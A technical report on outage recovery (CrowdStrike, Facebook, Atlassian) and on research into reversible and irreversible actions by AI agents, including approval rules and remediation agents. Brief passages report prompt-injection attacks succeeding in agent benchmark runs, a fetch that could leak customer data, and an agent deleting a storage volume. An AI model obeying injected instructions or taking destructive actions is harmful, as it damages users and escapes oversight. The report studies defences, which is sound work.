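Companies sometimes have to delete data permanently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right in many cases to have their personal data erased without undue delay. A soft-deleted account still contains the data, and so does every backup made before the request. Shortening the waiting period before permanent deletion and keeping backups for less time removes the data sooner, but it also gives the company less time to discover a mistake.

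Restoring a backup can also bring back accounts that customers had asked the company to erase. The company can keep a list of erased accounts outside the database, storing only their internal account numbers, and erase those accounts again after every restore. It can't remove a single customer from an immutable backup, so that customer's data stays there until the backup expires.

The need for permanent deletion also made Atlassian's outage worse. TechRadar (2022) quotes the company's explanation that its script had two modes, one that marked data for deletion and one that deleted it permanently for compliance reasons. Staff ran it with the wrong list and in the wrong mode. In the other mode, the same list would still have taken hundreds of sites offline, but staff could have recovered their data without backups. It would be harder to make that mistake if permanent deletion were in a separate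 tool that had its own credentials and required a second person's approval. A company could then also give an agent the everyday delete command without the permanent one.

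## Machines that can no longer receive the fix

A good copy of the data or software helps only if the team can get it onto the broken machine. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so people had to repair them one at a time.

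### What was in Channel File 291

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see every new process and stop malware from writing files. But an error there crashes the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually ends only that program.

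CrowdStrike updates the sensor through normal software releases and, between releases, through channel files. These files are configuration data rather than code, and they contain patterns for recognising new kinds of attack. Channel File 291 covers attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the patterns in this file could test 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because every earlier pattern and the automated tests used a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

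On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. The program that checks channel files before release accepted this pattern because it was also written to expect 21 inputs from the sensor. On customers' computers, the driver had a list of only 20 memory addresses. It read past the end of the list (an out-of-bounds read), found a value that was not a valid address, and tried to use it as one. Because this happened in the kernel, it crashed Windows.

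Restarting the computer rarely helped. The sensor saves channel files on the disk, and the driver loads early in the boot process to catch malware that starts before other programs. After a restart, the driver loaded, read the same file, and usually crashed the computer again before it could download anything.

The dates below come from the root cause analysis and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

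| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases sensor 7.11, which contains the mismatch |
| 5 March | The new type of pattern passes a stress test, and the first one goes to customers |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more patterns go out and work as expected |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | The pattern that needs a 21st input goes out |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are online |

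CrowdStrike lists the success of earlier patterns among its reasons for trusting the new ones. But those four patterns used a wildcard, so their success was no evidence about a pattern without one.

The rollback completely protected computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes, because they never received the faulty file. It did almost nothing for computers that had already crashed. In terms of the earlier model, r was short, but p was close to zero on the machines that needed help.

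### Repairing the computers by hand

The repair was simple. Someone had to start the computer in safe mode and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Safe mode starts Windows with a minimal set of drivers, so CrowdStrike's driver did not load and the computer stayed up long enough for the repair.

Disk encryption slowed the repairs. Many companies encrypt their computers with BitLocker, a Windows feature that prevents a thief from reading the disk. The computer can usually unlock the disk by itself during a normal start, but Microsoft's *Windows recovery environment* notes that some repair tools require a recovery key. Each disk has its own 48-digit key, so technicians had to look up each one and type it in. If a company kept its keys on a Windows server that had also crashed, it had to repair that server first. TechTarget reported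 a possible workaround for the BitLocker problem.

Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. Each technician has 200 computers to repair, which takes 50 hours without breaks. If looking up and typing the key adds five minutes to each repair, the total rises to 67 hours. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million computers would take about 2.1 million hours of work, or more than a thousand people working for a year.

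The 8.5 million estimate comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which puts the affected share at less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was so large because many of the affected machines ran critical services. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published repair scripts, which shorten the work on each computer but still have to be loaded onto it.

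Some large companies recovered most of their systems quickly. CRN's *Microsoft* quotes a United Airlines statement from late on the Friday of the outage that most of its systems had recovered. But United was still warning customers about delays on Saturday, and it is hard to tell from "most systems" how many individual computers were working.

CrowdStrike's figure of 99%, ten days after the outage, is also hard to interpret. It compares the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update, and it includes sensors on computers that never crashed. If Falcon ran on 25 million Windows computers, for example, the missing 1% would be 250,000 computers, or about 3% of those that crashed. But the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so we can't tell from this figure whether the missing computers were still broken or just switched off.

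Deleting a file from the security product was the right repair in this case, even though it sounds riskier than a restart or a rollback. The rollback could not reach the crashed computers, and restarting them usually led to another crash. The deletion was also fairly safe because CrowdStrike still had the file and the sensor could download a corrected version once Windows was running. Deleting the wrong file could have left the computer unprotected or made the damage worse. The risk therefore depended on which file the technician deleted and whether another copy existed, and a rule that simply forbids an AI agent to delete files would ignore both.

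### The recovery path must not depend on what broke

A rollback works only if the path that delivers it does not depend on what broke. Let B be the set of things that the fault has put out of action, and N the set of things the rollback needs. The rollback can go ahead only if

B ∩ N = ∅.

N has to include indirect needs. CrowdStrike's rollback needed a working copy of Windows on the customer's computer. Manual repair needed a recovery key, and retrieving the key might need a working server. Teams often overlook such needs because they are always met on a normal day.

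On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its network and many of its repair tools at the same time. According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

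The disconnection then made Facebook's servers impossible to find. Facebook's smaller sites run its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. A DNS server that can't reach the data centres stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because users can go to another. But the entire backbone was down, so every site stopped announcing its location at once, even though the DNS servers still worked.

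Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and many of their internal tools had stopped working because they relied on DNS. The out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails, was also down. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. Getting in and starting work took extra time, because the company had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to modify, even in person. According to Communications of the ACM, the outage started at around 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening.

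Reconnecting the backbone restored access to everything else, but Facebook could not safely turn on all its services at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches, so engineers increased the load gradually. They had practised this in "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but Facebook had never simulated losing the whole backbone.

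Facebook thinks that slower recovery from a rare outage is worth accepting for better security every day. That is probably right, and companies make a similar trade-off when they encrypt their disks. But a company can reduce the delay without weakening its security by practising the emergency entry procedure and keeping recovery keys somewhere that does not depend on the computers they unlock.

An emergency path is much less useful if the same fault can close both it and the normal path. Suppose each path fails in 1% of incidents. Both fail in one incident in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but in one in 100 if the paths always fail together, in which case the emergency path adds nothing. A network diagram may not show which case applies. A team can find out by disconnecting the normal path in a drill and trying to repair something through the emergency path.

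### Updating a few computers first

The simplest protection is to limit how many machines a faulty update can break. CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to channel files, which the company sent out quickly to keep up with new attacks.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages. After canary testing, a new pattern goes to successively larger groups of computers, with a waiting period before each expansion. Customers can also choose where and when they receive these updates.

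If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped there, 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Those 85,000 would still have needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike would also have needed to notice the crashes, and a computer that crashes during startup may be unable to send an error report. Monitoring therefore has to count sensors that have stopped reporting as well as errors that arrive.

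Waiting also leaves the remaining customers without the newest protection. If an attack is already spreading, a delay of several hours could be riskier than an update that has a small chance of being faulty. A company could reasonably move faster for an urgent threat, but even a ten-minute pause after updating the first group would probably have exposed a fault that crashed computers as quickly as this one did.

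### Falling back after a failed start

Some devices can undo a bad system update without any outside help. Many Android phones and Chromebooks have two system partitions, which are separate areas of storage that can each contain a complete operating system. An update works like this:

1. While the device runs from partition A, the updater writes the new version to partition B.
2. The updater tells the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, to try B a limited number of times.
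3. If B starts successfully, the new system marks itself as working.
4. If B uses up its attempts without setting that mark, the bootloader goes back to A.

This resembles a blue-green release on a single device. The fallback does not depend on a network, a technician, or any working part of the new system, but it requires storage for two systems and a bootloader that the update has not damaged.

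Two partitions would not necessarily have protected CrowdStrike's customers. The channel file arrived separately from Windows updates, and if both copies of Windows had loaded it from a shared part of the disk, both would have crashed. The fallback has to cover whatever can stop the computer from starting, including data files that a driver reads.

A security program could apply the same idea to its own files. It would write a note to the disk before loading a new channel file and delete the note after, say, ten minutes without a crash. If the note was still there at the next start, the program would load the previous file. This would catch a crash that happened within seconds of loading the file but not one that happened an hour later, much like the delayed crashes at Azure Front Door. An attacker able to crash the computer repeatedly might also force it to use older patterns that did not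 recognise their attack.

### Fetching a repair from the recovery environment

Windows computers have a small separate system, the Windows Recovery Environment, which can run when the main system will not start. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft added Quick Machine Recovery, which lets this environment look for a repair online. Windows Central's *What's Quick Machine Recovery and how to set it up* reports that the feature became available for Windows 11 Home and Pro with the August 2025 security update.

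Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes how a computer that repeatedly fails to start boots into the recovery environment, connects to a network and searches Windows Update for a repair. If it finds one, it installs the repair and restarts. If Windows still does not start, the computer returns to the recovery environment and repeats the process. An administrator can set it to keep searching at intervals when no repair is available yet.

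This would have suited the July 2024 outage well, because the recovery environment does not load the faulty driver and millions of computers needed the same repair. But Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that the feature does not roll a PC back and that Microsoft has to publish a fix first. An outage therefore lasts at least as long as it takes to find the fault, write a repair and publish it.

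The online search is on by default for home computers and others that no organisation manages, but off for company-managed computers, which are the most likely to run a product like Falcon. Administrators have to turn it on before a crash, since a crashed computer can't receive new settings either. The feature supports wired connections and Wi-Fi networks with an ordinary WPA or WPA2 password. It may not work on office networks that require each employee to log in with a personal account, so staff might have to connect laptops there by cable.

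Microsoft has good reasons to let companies choose. Some do not want their computers to install repairs that their staff have not tested. Others keep sensitive machines off the internet and need another way to reach them.

### Managing a machine from outside its operating system

Many servers contain a second, small computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own software and usually its own network connection, and it keeps running when the main system is down, as long as the server has power. Through it, an administrator can see the server's screen, restart the server, or start it from a repair disk supplied over the network. An administrator could have used it to open safe mode on a server stuck in the CrowdStrike crash loop and delete the faulty file without travelling to the data centre.

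This is one form of out-of-band management. Routers often have a similar connection, which a team can reach over a separate internet line or a mobile network. Ordinary laptops and airport display screens usually lack one, so out-of-band management would have helped with only some of the 8.5 million computers.

The separate connection also must not depend on the systems that are down. If administrators find the controllers through the company's normal DNS, or log in with accounts stored on the servers they are trying to repair, they may be locked out during the outage. They can avoid this by keeping a local list of the controllers' IP addresses and some emergency accounts that work without the main network. These accounts need careful protection, because anyone who takes over a management controller can control the server.

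### What had changed by the end of 2026

CrowdStrike fixed the fault in several places. By 27 July 2024, its build tools checked that the sensor supplied the right number of inputs. Its engineers also wrote a check that prevents the driver from reading past the end of the input list, and scheduled it for release to customers by 9 August. The company now tests every field with something other than a wildcard. Any one of these measures would probably have prevented the July crash, but they mostly protect against the same kind of mistake. Staged deployment also limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of.

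Microsoft has been working on a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel. If a security program crashes there, Windows should keep running and can download a fix. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of the platform for July 2025. Microsoft's *What's next* announced its general availability on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Security programs can use the platform, for example, to monitor files and processes and to block suspicious activity. The platform also includes recovery mechanisms for a security program or rule that causes trouble during startup.

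Security vendors are only beginning to adopt the platform. Sophos and Bitdefender planned to release their first products for it in the last quarter of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that Falcon will keep its kernel driver. In 2024, CrowdStrike wrote that it was already moving functions out of the kernel as new versions of Windows allowed, but that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

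Microsoft has also added broader recovery tools. Petri's *Ignite 2025* lists point-in-time restore and cloud rebuild among the features Microsoft announced at its 2025 conference. *Fixing a broken Windows 11 PC just got easier* (Endicott, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft was rolling out a tool that returns the whole system to an earlier state without erasing personal files. *Windows 11 Adds Cloud Rebuild To Rescue Bricked Computers* (Harper, 2026) reported in November that Cloud Rebuild had reached a preview version of Windows 11.

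A system rollback could end a crash loop before Microsoft had published a specific repair, if the saved state was older than the faulty file. The computer might then download the file again if the vendor had not yet withdrawn it. CrowdStrike's customers would have faced that problem for at most 78 minutes.

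## What makes an action reversible

An AI agent that may take only reversible actions must recognise them before it acts, and it can't do this from the name of a command alone. Deleting a file repaired the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed, but deleting a storage volume cut PocketOS off from its customers' bookings. Database researchers began studying this problem in the 1980s, and in the last few years others have adapted their ideas to AI agents.

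### Exact inverses

An action has an exact inverse if a second action returns the system to its earlier state. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write this as

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id,

where exec(a) is the effect of carrying out action a, the effect on the right comes first, and id changes nothing. Their examples are creating and then deleting a file, and setting and then clearing a flag.

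The formula describes an undo that follows the action immediately. In a running service, somebody has usually changed something else in between. Call that change b. The team wants to remove the effect of a and keep the effect of b, so it needs

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(b) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(b).

This holds if a and b commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. We can then swap them, and a⁻¹ cancels a.

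For example, an agent at the web shop adds 5 mugs to a stock count of 20 by mistake, and customers then buy 3, which leaves a count of 22. Subtracting 5 gives the correct count of 17. Restoring the saved count of 20 would put 3 sold mugs back on sale. If nobody had bought a mug, both methods would have given 20.

Many changes, such as merging the shop's two name columns, have no inverse operation, so the shop needs a saved copy.

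### Compensating actions and sagas

Some actions can't be undone exactly, even with a saved copy, but a second action can offset them well enough. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a use of such compensating actions in databases, where long transactions hold on to resources and delay short ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions offset the steps that completed.

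Suppose a travel site books a flight, a hotel and a car as a saga, and no car is available.

| Step | Result | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the flight for $400 | Succeeds | Cancel it for a $350 refund | A $50 fee |
| 2. Book the hotel for $300 | Succeeds | Cancel it for a full refund | A cancelled booking in the records |
| 3. Hire a car | Fails | None needed | Nothing |

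The site cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer loses $50, and another traveller may have found the flight full before the cancellation and taken the train. As with the mugs, the airline has to free one seat rather than restore its earlier seat count, because other people have booked since.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* adds that a failed step doesn't always call for compensation. If a hotel is full, it is usually better to offer the customer another one than to cancel her flights, and she should make that choice herself.

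A compensating action can also fail. If the site sends a refund and the confirmation gets lost, it has to try again without paying twice. Microsoft therefore recommends idempotent operations, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. The refund could include the booking number, so the payment service ignores a second request for the same booking.

Microsoft also advises leaving irreversible steps until all the important checks have succeeded. Similarly, booking the flight last avoids the cancellation fee, though the fare may rise in the meantime. If the hotel and the car each have a 10% chance of being unavailable, booking the flight first costs an average of $9.50 in cancellation fees.

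### Rewinding a mail server

A saga needs a compensating action for every step, which somebody has to write in advance. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, wanted operators to be able to recover from mistakes that nobody had foreseen. They built an undo system for a mail server with three stages:

1. Rewind: the system restores a snapshot of the whole server, including its operating system.
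2. Repair: the operator makes any changes she likes.
3. Replay: the system repeats what users did after the snapshot, but on the repaired server.

Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter, which then discards real mail for two hours. A backup would lack that mail, but with replay, the repaired server receives it again and handles it correctly.

To make this possible, a separate program in front of the server records each request before the server processes it. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did, since the server may have handled the request incorrectly. Each message gets a permanent identifier because a mail server's numbering can change.

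Replay can change messages that people have already read. The repaired filter might, for example, remove a message that a user opened an hour ago. The system keeps a fingerprint of what it has shown each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message the user has seen is missing or different, the system adds a note to her mailbox with an apology and an explanation. It doesn't mention new messages, since adding them is usually the purpose of the repair. If she deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, the system can cancel the deletion and tell her, because she might have kept the corrected version.

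The system treats rejected mail similarly. It tells the sender at once that delivery failed but that it will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs the server in that time, the message arrives. After the final rejection, the system doesn't deliver the message during a replay, because the sender may already have taken other action.

Rolling back can restore the server's data to an earlier state, but users still remember what they read, so the note in the mailbox is a compensating action. Brown and Patterson didn't try to retrieve mail that users had sent to other people.

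Recovery was fairly slow. With 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took almost ten minutes, or eight seconds if the operator gave up the ability to undo the rewind. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original peak traffic, so half an hour of work took about 23 minutes to replay. At that rate, if nobody noticed a mistake for ten hours, replaying the work done since then would take nearly eight hours. Most of the delay came from logging in again for every request, which better software could reduce. In a later study with human operators, Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) found that the tool made the mail service more dependable but that its behaviour still needed some improvement.

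### Saved state, authority and outsiders

An agent has to know whether it can undo an action itself, in the system where it is working. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
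3. Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

An action that meets all three is reversible in the strict sense. One that meets only some of them may be reversible by someone else. For example, Railway could recover PocketOS's deleted database, but PocketOS and its agent could not because they had no access to Railway's off-site backups.

Whether an action is reversible therefore depends as much on the agent's permissions as on the action. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early system for running agents' actions, notes that an agent with full access to a database or file system can undo its changes, but an agent using an email service such as Gmail may not be able to. The agent can sometimes get around this by saving a copy of a message before deleting it.

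Reversibility also runs out. If the saved copy expires at time t₁, the agent loses its authority at t₂, and the first outsider sees the change at t₃, then the action is reversible only until

min(t₁, t₂, t₃).

Suppose an agent changes the price of a jacket from $120 to $12 at 14:00. The shop keeps old prices for 30 days and the agent has permission to change prices all day, but a customer opens the page at 14:03. On a strict reading, the change was reversible for only three minutes. That seems too strict if the customer only looked at the jacket and left. If the agent had published a password instead, one reader might be enough to cause lasting harm. The shop could reasonably treat the price change as reversible until a customer orders the jacket, but it has to decide on this rule before it can classify the action.

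### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Actions that change nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Actions that meet all three requirements | Act, then notify someone |
| R2: compensable | Actions that a known further step can offset at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
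| R3: hard to recover | Actions whose recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, and any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction and other effects that nobody can recall or offset | Never act alone |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool gets R4. The classes are based on the tool working as requested, so they don't cover malfunctions.

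A company can move an action to a lower class in its own systems, for example by saving a copy of a file before the agent edits it. The software must confirm that the copy exists before each edit; otherwise, the original class applies. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

Read literally, R3 would require a remediation agent to ask before every restart, because restarting a program affects its availability, even though restarting is one of the simplest mitigations. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 mixes actions that are hard to undo with actions that are sensitive for other reasons.

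They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Of these, 333 only read information. The other 203 can change something, and their labels were as follows:

- R1: 31 tools (15%)
- R2: 18 tools (9%)
- R3: 39 tools (19%)
- R4: 115 tools (57%)

An agent limited to R0 and R1 could therefore use 364 of the 536 tools, but only 31 of those change anything. The limit may be less strict in practice than these counts suggest, because a tool's basic label reflects the most serious thing it can do. A tool that can run any database command gets R4 even if an agent uses it only for harmless commands, although extra rules can lower the class of particular commands. The registry also counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

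MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi were able to convert these annotations into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the classes (24.5%) differed from the registry's. The annotations gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. If a company required approval for R2 and above, relying on the annotations would mean skipping approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry, and requiring it for 41 that don't. Ten of the tools labelled R4 were annotated as read-only. The annotations can't express compensation, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison got a different class.

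### How reliable the labels are

We can't tell from this comparison which side is right, because the registry's labels are drafts that its authors wrote with AI's help. Sufi, one of the two authors, did the only human review, looking at 150 tools and rating 148. An AI system proposed 139 of those ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches.

Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry. Sufi chose a higher class for 67 tools and a lower one for six. Most of the disagreement was about the middle classes. Ratings matched for only 17 of the 80 tools labelled R1, R2 or R3, compared with 58 of the 68 labelled R0 or R4.

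The review covered all 31 tools labelled R1. Sufi left one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. If Sufi is right, almost none of the state-changing tools are exactly restorable as they come. Some of the disagreement is over definitions, such as whether a notification that another person might see counts as outside observation. At least one AI suggestion was wrong because it did not account for a browser search tool's ability to write its results to a file. The review is therefore weak evidence for any particular label, but it suggests that 31 is too high a count for R1.

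Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of their classification rules, and all passed. Because they derived the expected answers from those same rules, the checks show that the software follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are correct.

### What happened when they tried to undo things

The experiments are more convincing because they tested whether an undo worked instead of asking someone's opinion. In one set, an agent's tool edited a text file, and a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi compared three methods of removing the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the file's contents before the agent's edit, right after it, and now, so it can remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's.

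| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

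The results were the same for all four versions of the text. When the file was left alone, the colleague's work was safe, but the agent's mistake remained for a person to fix. In a further test, the backup was unavailable, and the software treated the edit as R4 and didn't make it.

They found exceptions in Git, a widely used version control system. An agent can save a change as a commit, which the registry labels R1 because a soft reset moves the history back one step. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the reset restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. If a colleague had added a commit since, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's. The colleague's file stayed on the disk. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this mistake.

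The database SQLite had a similar problem. Creating a table and then dropping it normally restored the database. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained, which is harmless but makes the restoration inexact. If somebody had added a row to the new table in the meantime, dropping the table deleted that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have passed.

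The registry puts SQLite's tool for changing rows in R4 because each change becomes final at once, so a later cancel command has nothing to act on. But when the researchers had saved the old values, they could reverse the change and skip any row that somebody had edited since. The tool's class therefore depended on whether anyone had saved those values.

Whether an action is reversible sometimes also depends on other software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

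Waghmare and Sufi chose these small, artificial cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails. People also made their edits one after another. If a colleague saves a file between the check and the restore, even the cautious methods might erase the new work.

### Actions that become irreversible during a task

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page normally changes nothing, but an agent that has read a customer's home address can include that address in the URL, which sends it to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises such fetches to R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the company has approved the destination.

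They tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the benchmarks AgentDojo and τ²-bench. In 949 runs, the data the agent read contained an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval for every write. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats web requests as possible leaks.

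The rule would not have reduced the number of approvals. The 1,209 ordinary runs would have needed 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule, or about 1.6 per run either way. Saving copies of files first would have removed the need for only one approval. Nobody reran the agents, so we don't know what they would have done after a refusal, or how often people would have approved an attack.

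### Finding the way back before acting

The registry stores a class for each tool, whereas *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a recovery sequence for each action before the agent may carry it out. A person first records which tools can undo which others, under what conditions, and what is lost in the process. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these entries, checks the conditions against the current data, and assembles the steps that would reverse the change.

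Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. A step that only compensates scores w(1 − ℓ), where w is the author's confidence in the entry and ℓ is the loss, such as a cancellation fee. If w is 0.95, a loss of 10% gives 0.855 and a loss of 20% gives 0.76. Using up something irreplaceable or sending something to the outside world scores 0. The whole sequence π gets the score of its worst step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u).

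POLAR blocks the action if it can't find a complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. The score depends only on the worst step, so a sequence with five cancellation fees can score the same as a sequence with one. POLAR adds up the losses only when choosing between sequences that have already passed.

In the airline tests, the agent could cancel a reservation and rebook the same flight, but the new booking would have a different number. Kang and colleagues therefore class cancelling as compensable. This is sensible because the passenger or another system may still be using the old number.

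On simulated customer service tasks, POLAR improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of six models and three fields. The clearest gains came from four weaker models on airline tasks. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Most of the actions POLAR blocked there were returns and exchanges that the customers may well have wanted.

It isn't clear that the recovery search caused the gains. In one test, POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so it refused practically every change, and the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak models may simply do better when they can't change bookings. POLAR also never carried out its recovery sequences, so we don't know how many would have worked. The sequences could still help a person who has to approve an action, because she can check them for missing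 steps.

Zhai and colleagues study cases where a user changes her mind while the agent is working. They grade actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. This is confusing because the word usually means that doing something twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent in that usual sense, even though it removes the file.

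They measure a task's flexibility by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible, called ρ. For the registry of 536 tools, counting R0 and R1, ρ would be 0.68, mainly because so many of the tools only read. They conclude that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent with nine tools for looking things up and one for sending money has a ρ of 0.9, even if half its steps send money.

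Their main argument doesn't depend on this formula. Once an agent has sent an email or paid a bill, better planning can't remove the consequences, but the agent can avoid undoing more than necessary. Their method goes back to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, and keeps all the earlier work. In 1,008 runs across five methods, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were about equally good (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). The tools were simulated and came with the correct grades, which Waghmare and Sufi found difficult to assign.

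A person can also check the grades before an undo begins. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a system that controls ordinary applications through their screens. It previews each rollback and marks the steps that it can't reverse automatically. The system restored an earlier state in four of six trials. Two other agents, which had no undo function, failed in all eight of theirs.

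### Harm before the undo

A reversible action can still do harm while it lasts. If an agent switches off the shop's checkout by mistake, someone can switch it back on and restore the earlier state exactly. But suppose the shop takes $600 an hour, and it takes 25 minutes to notice the mistake and five to correct it. The shop misses about $300 of sales, apart from customers who come back later. In general, if an action costs c per minute, the harm is

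c × (time to notice + time to undo).

Permanently deleting a temporary file, by contrast, is irreversible but usually harmless. A rule based only on reversibility would let the agent switch off the checkout but not delete the file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want companies to judge severity and permission separately.

Notifying someone after every reversible action, as they suggest for R1, shortens the time it takes to notice a mistake. For actions that an agent can't undo, Patil and colleagues recommend limiting the possible damage, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Limiting the damage also works for reversible actions that do harm until they are undone. The web shop could let its agent take at most one of the three servers out of service, so that customers can still order while someone finds out what went wrong.

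## Remediation agents that undo their failed attempts

The first repair a remediation agent tries is often wrong, even when the agent has found the fault. If the agent can undo that repair, it can try another without the first one interfering. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that works this way and proves that, under certain assumptions, its failed attempts can't leave a service worse than before.

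### How often agents choose the right repair

In Clark and colleagues' 2026 tests, STRATUS running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best, mitigating 78.5% of the 90 simulated incidents in SREGym. STRATUS with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, performed worst, at 40.4%. After a correct diagnosis, STRATUS with Sonnet mitigated 89% of incidents and made 1.9 attempts on average. After a wrong diagnosis, it made 3.8 attempts on average and still mitigated 62%, partly because a fault that persists after a repair is a sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

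Even a correct diagnosis often leads to the wrong repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave language models the logs, events and measurements from 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop and asked for a diagnosis and a repair. Five models that could also look up related material named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. But when they identified the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of each model's repairs were still invalid. About two thirds of the invalid repairs used the wrong kind of operation. None of the five models produced a valid repair for a DNS fault, where a typical mistake is to restart the affected service, which doesn't fix the name lookup.

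These figures may overstate the problem. A repair counted as valid only if it matched a list of accepted repairs for that incident, and about 30% of the errors were plausible operations in an incomplete or otherwise unacceptable plan. Qi and colleagues ran one model's repairs on a live system but counted a recovery only if the repair was on the list, so we don't know how many unlisted repairs would have worked. The models also had only one try and never saw its effect.

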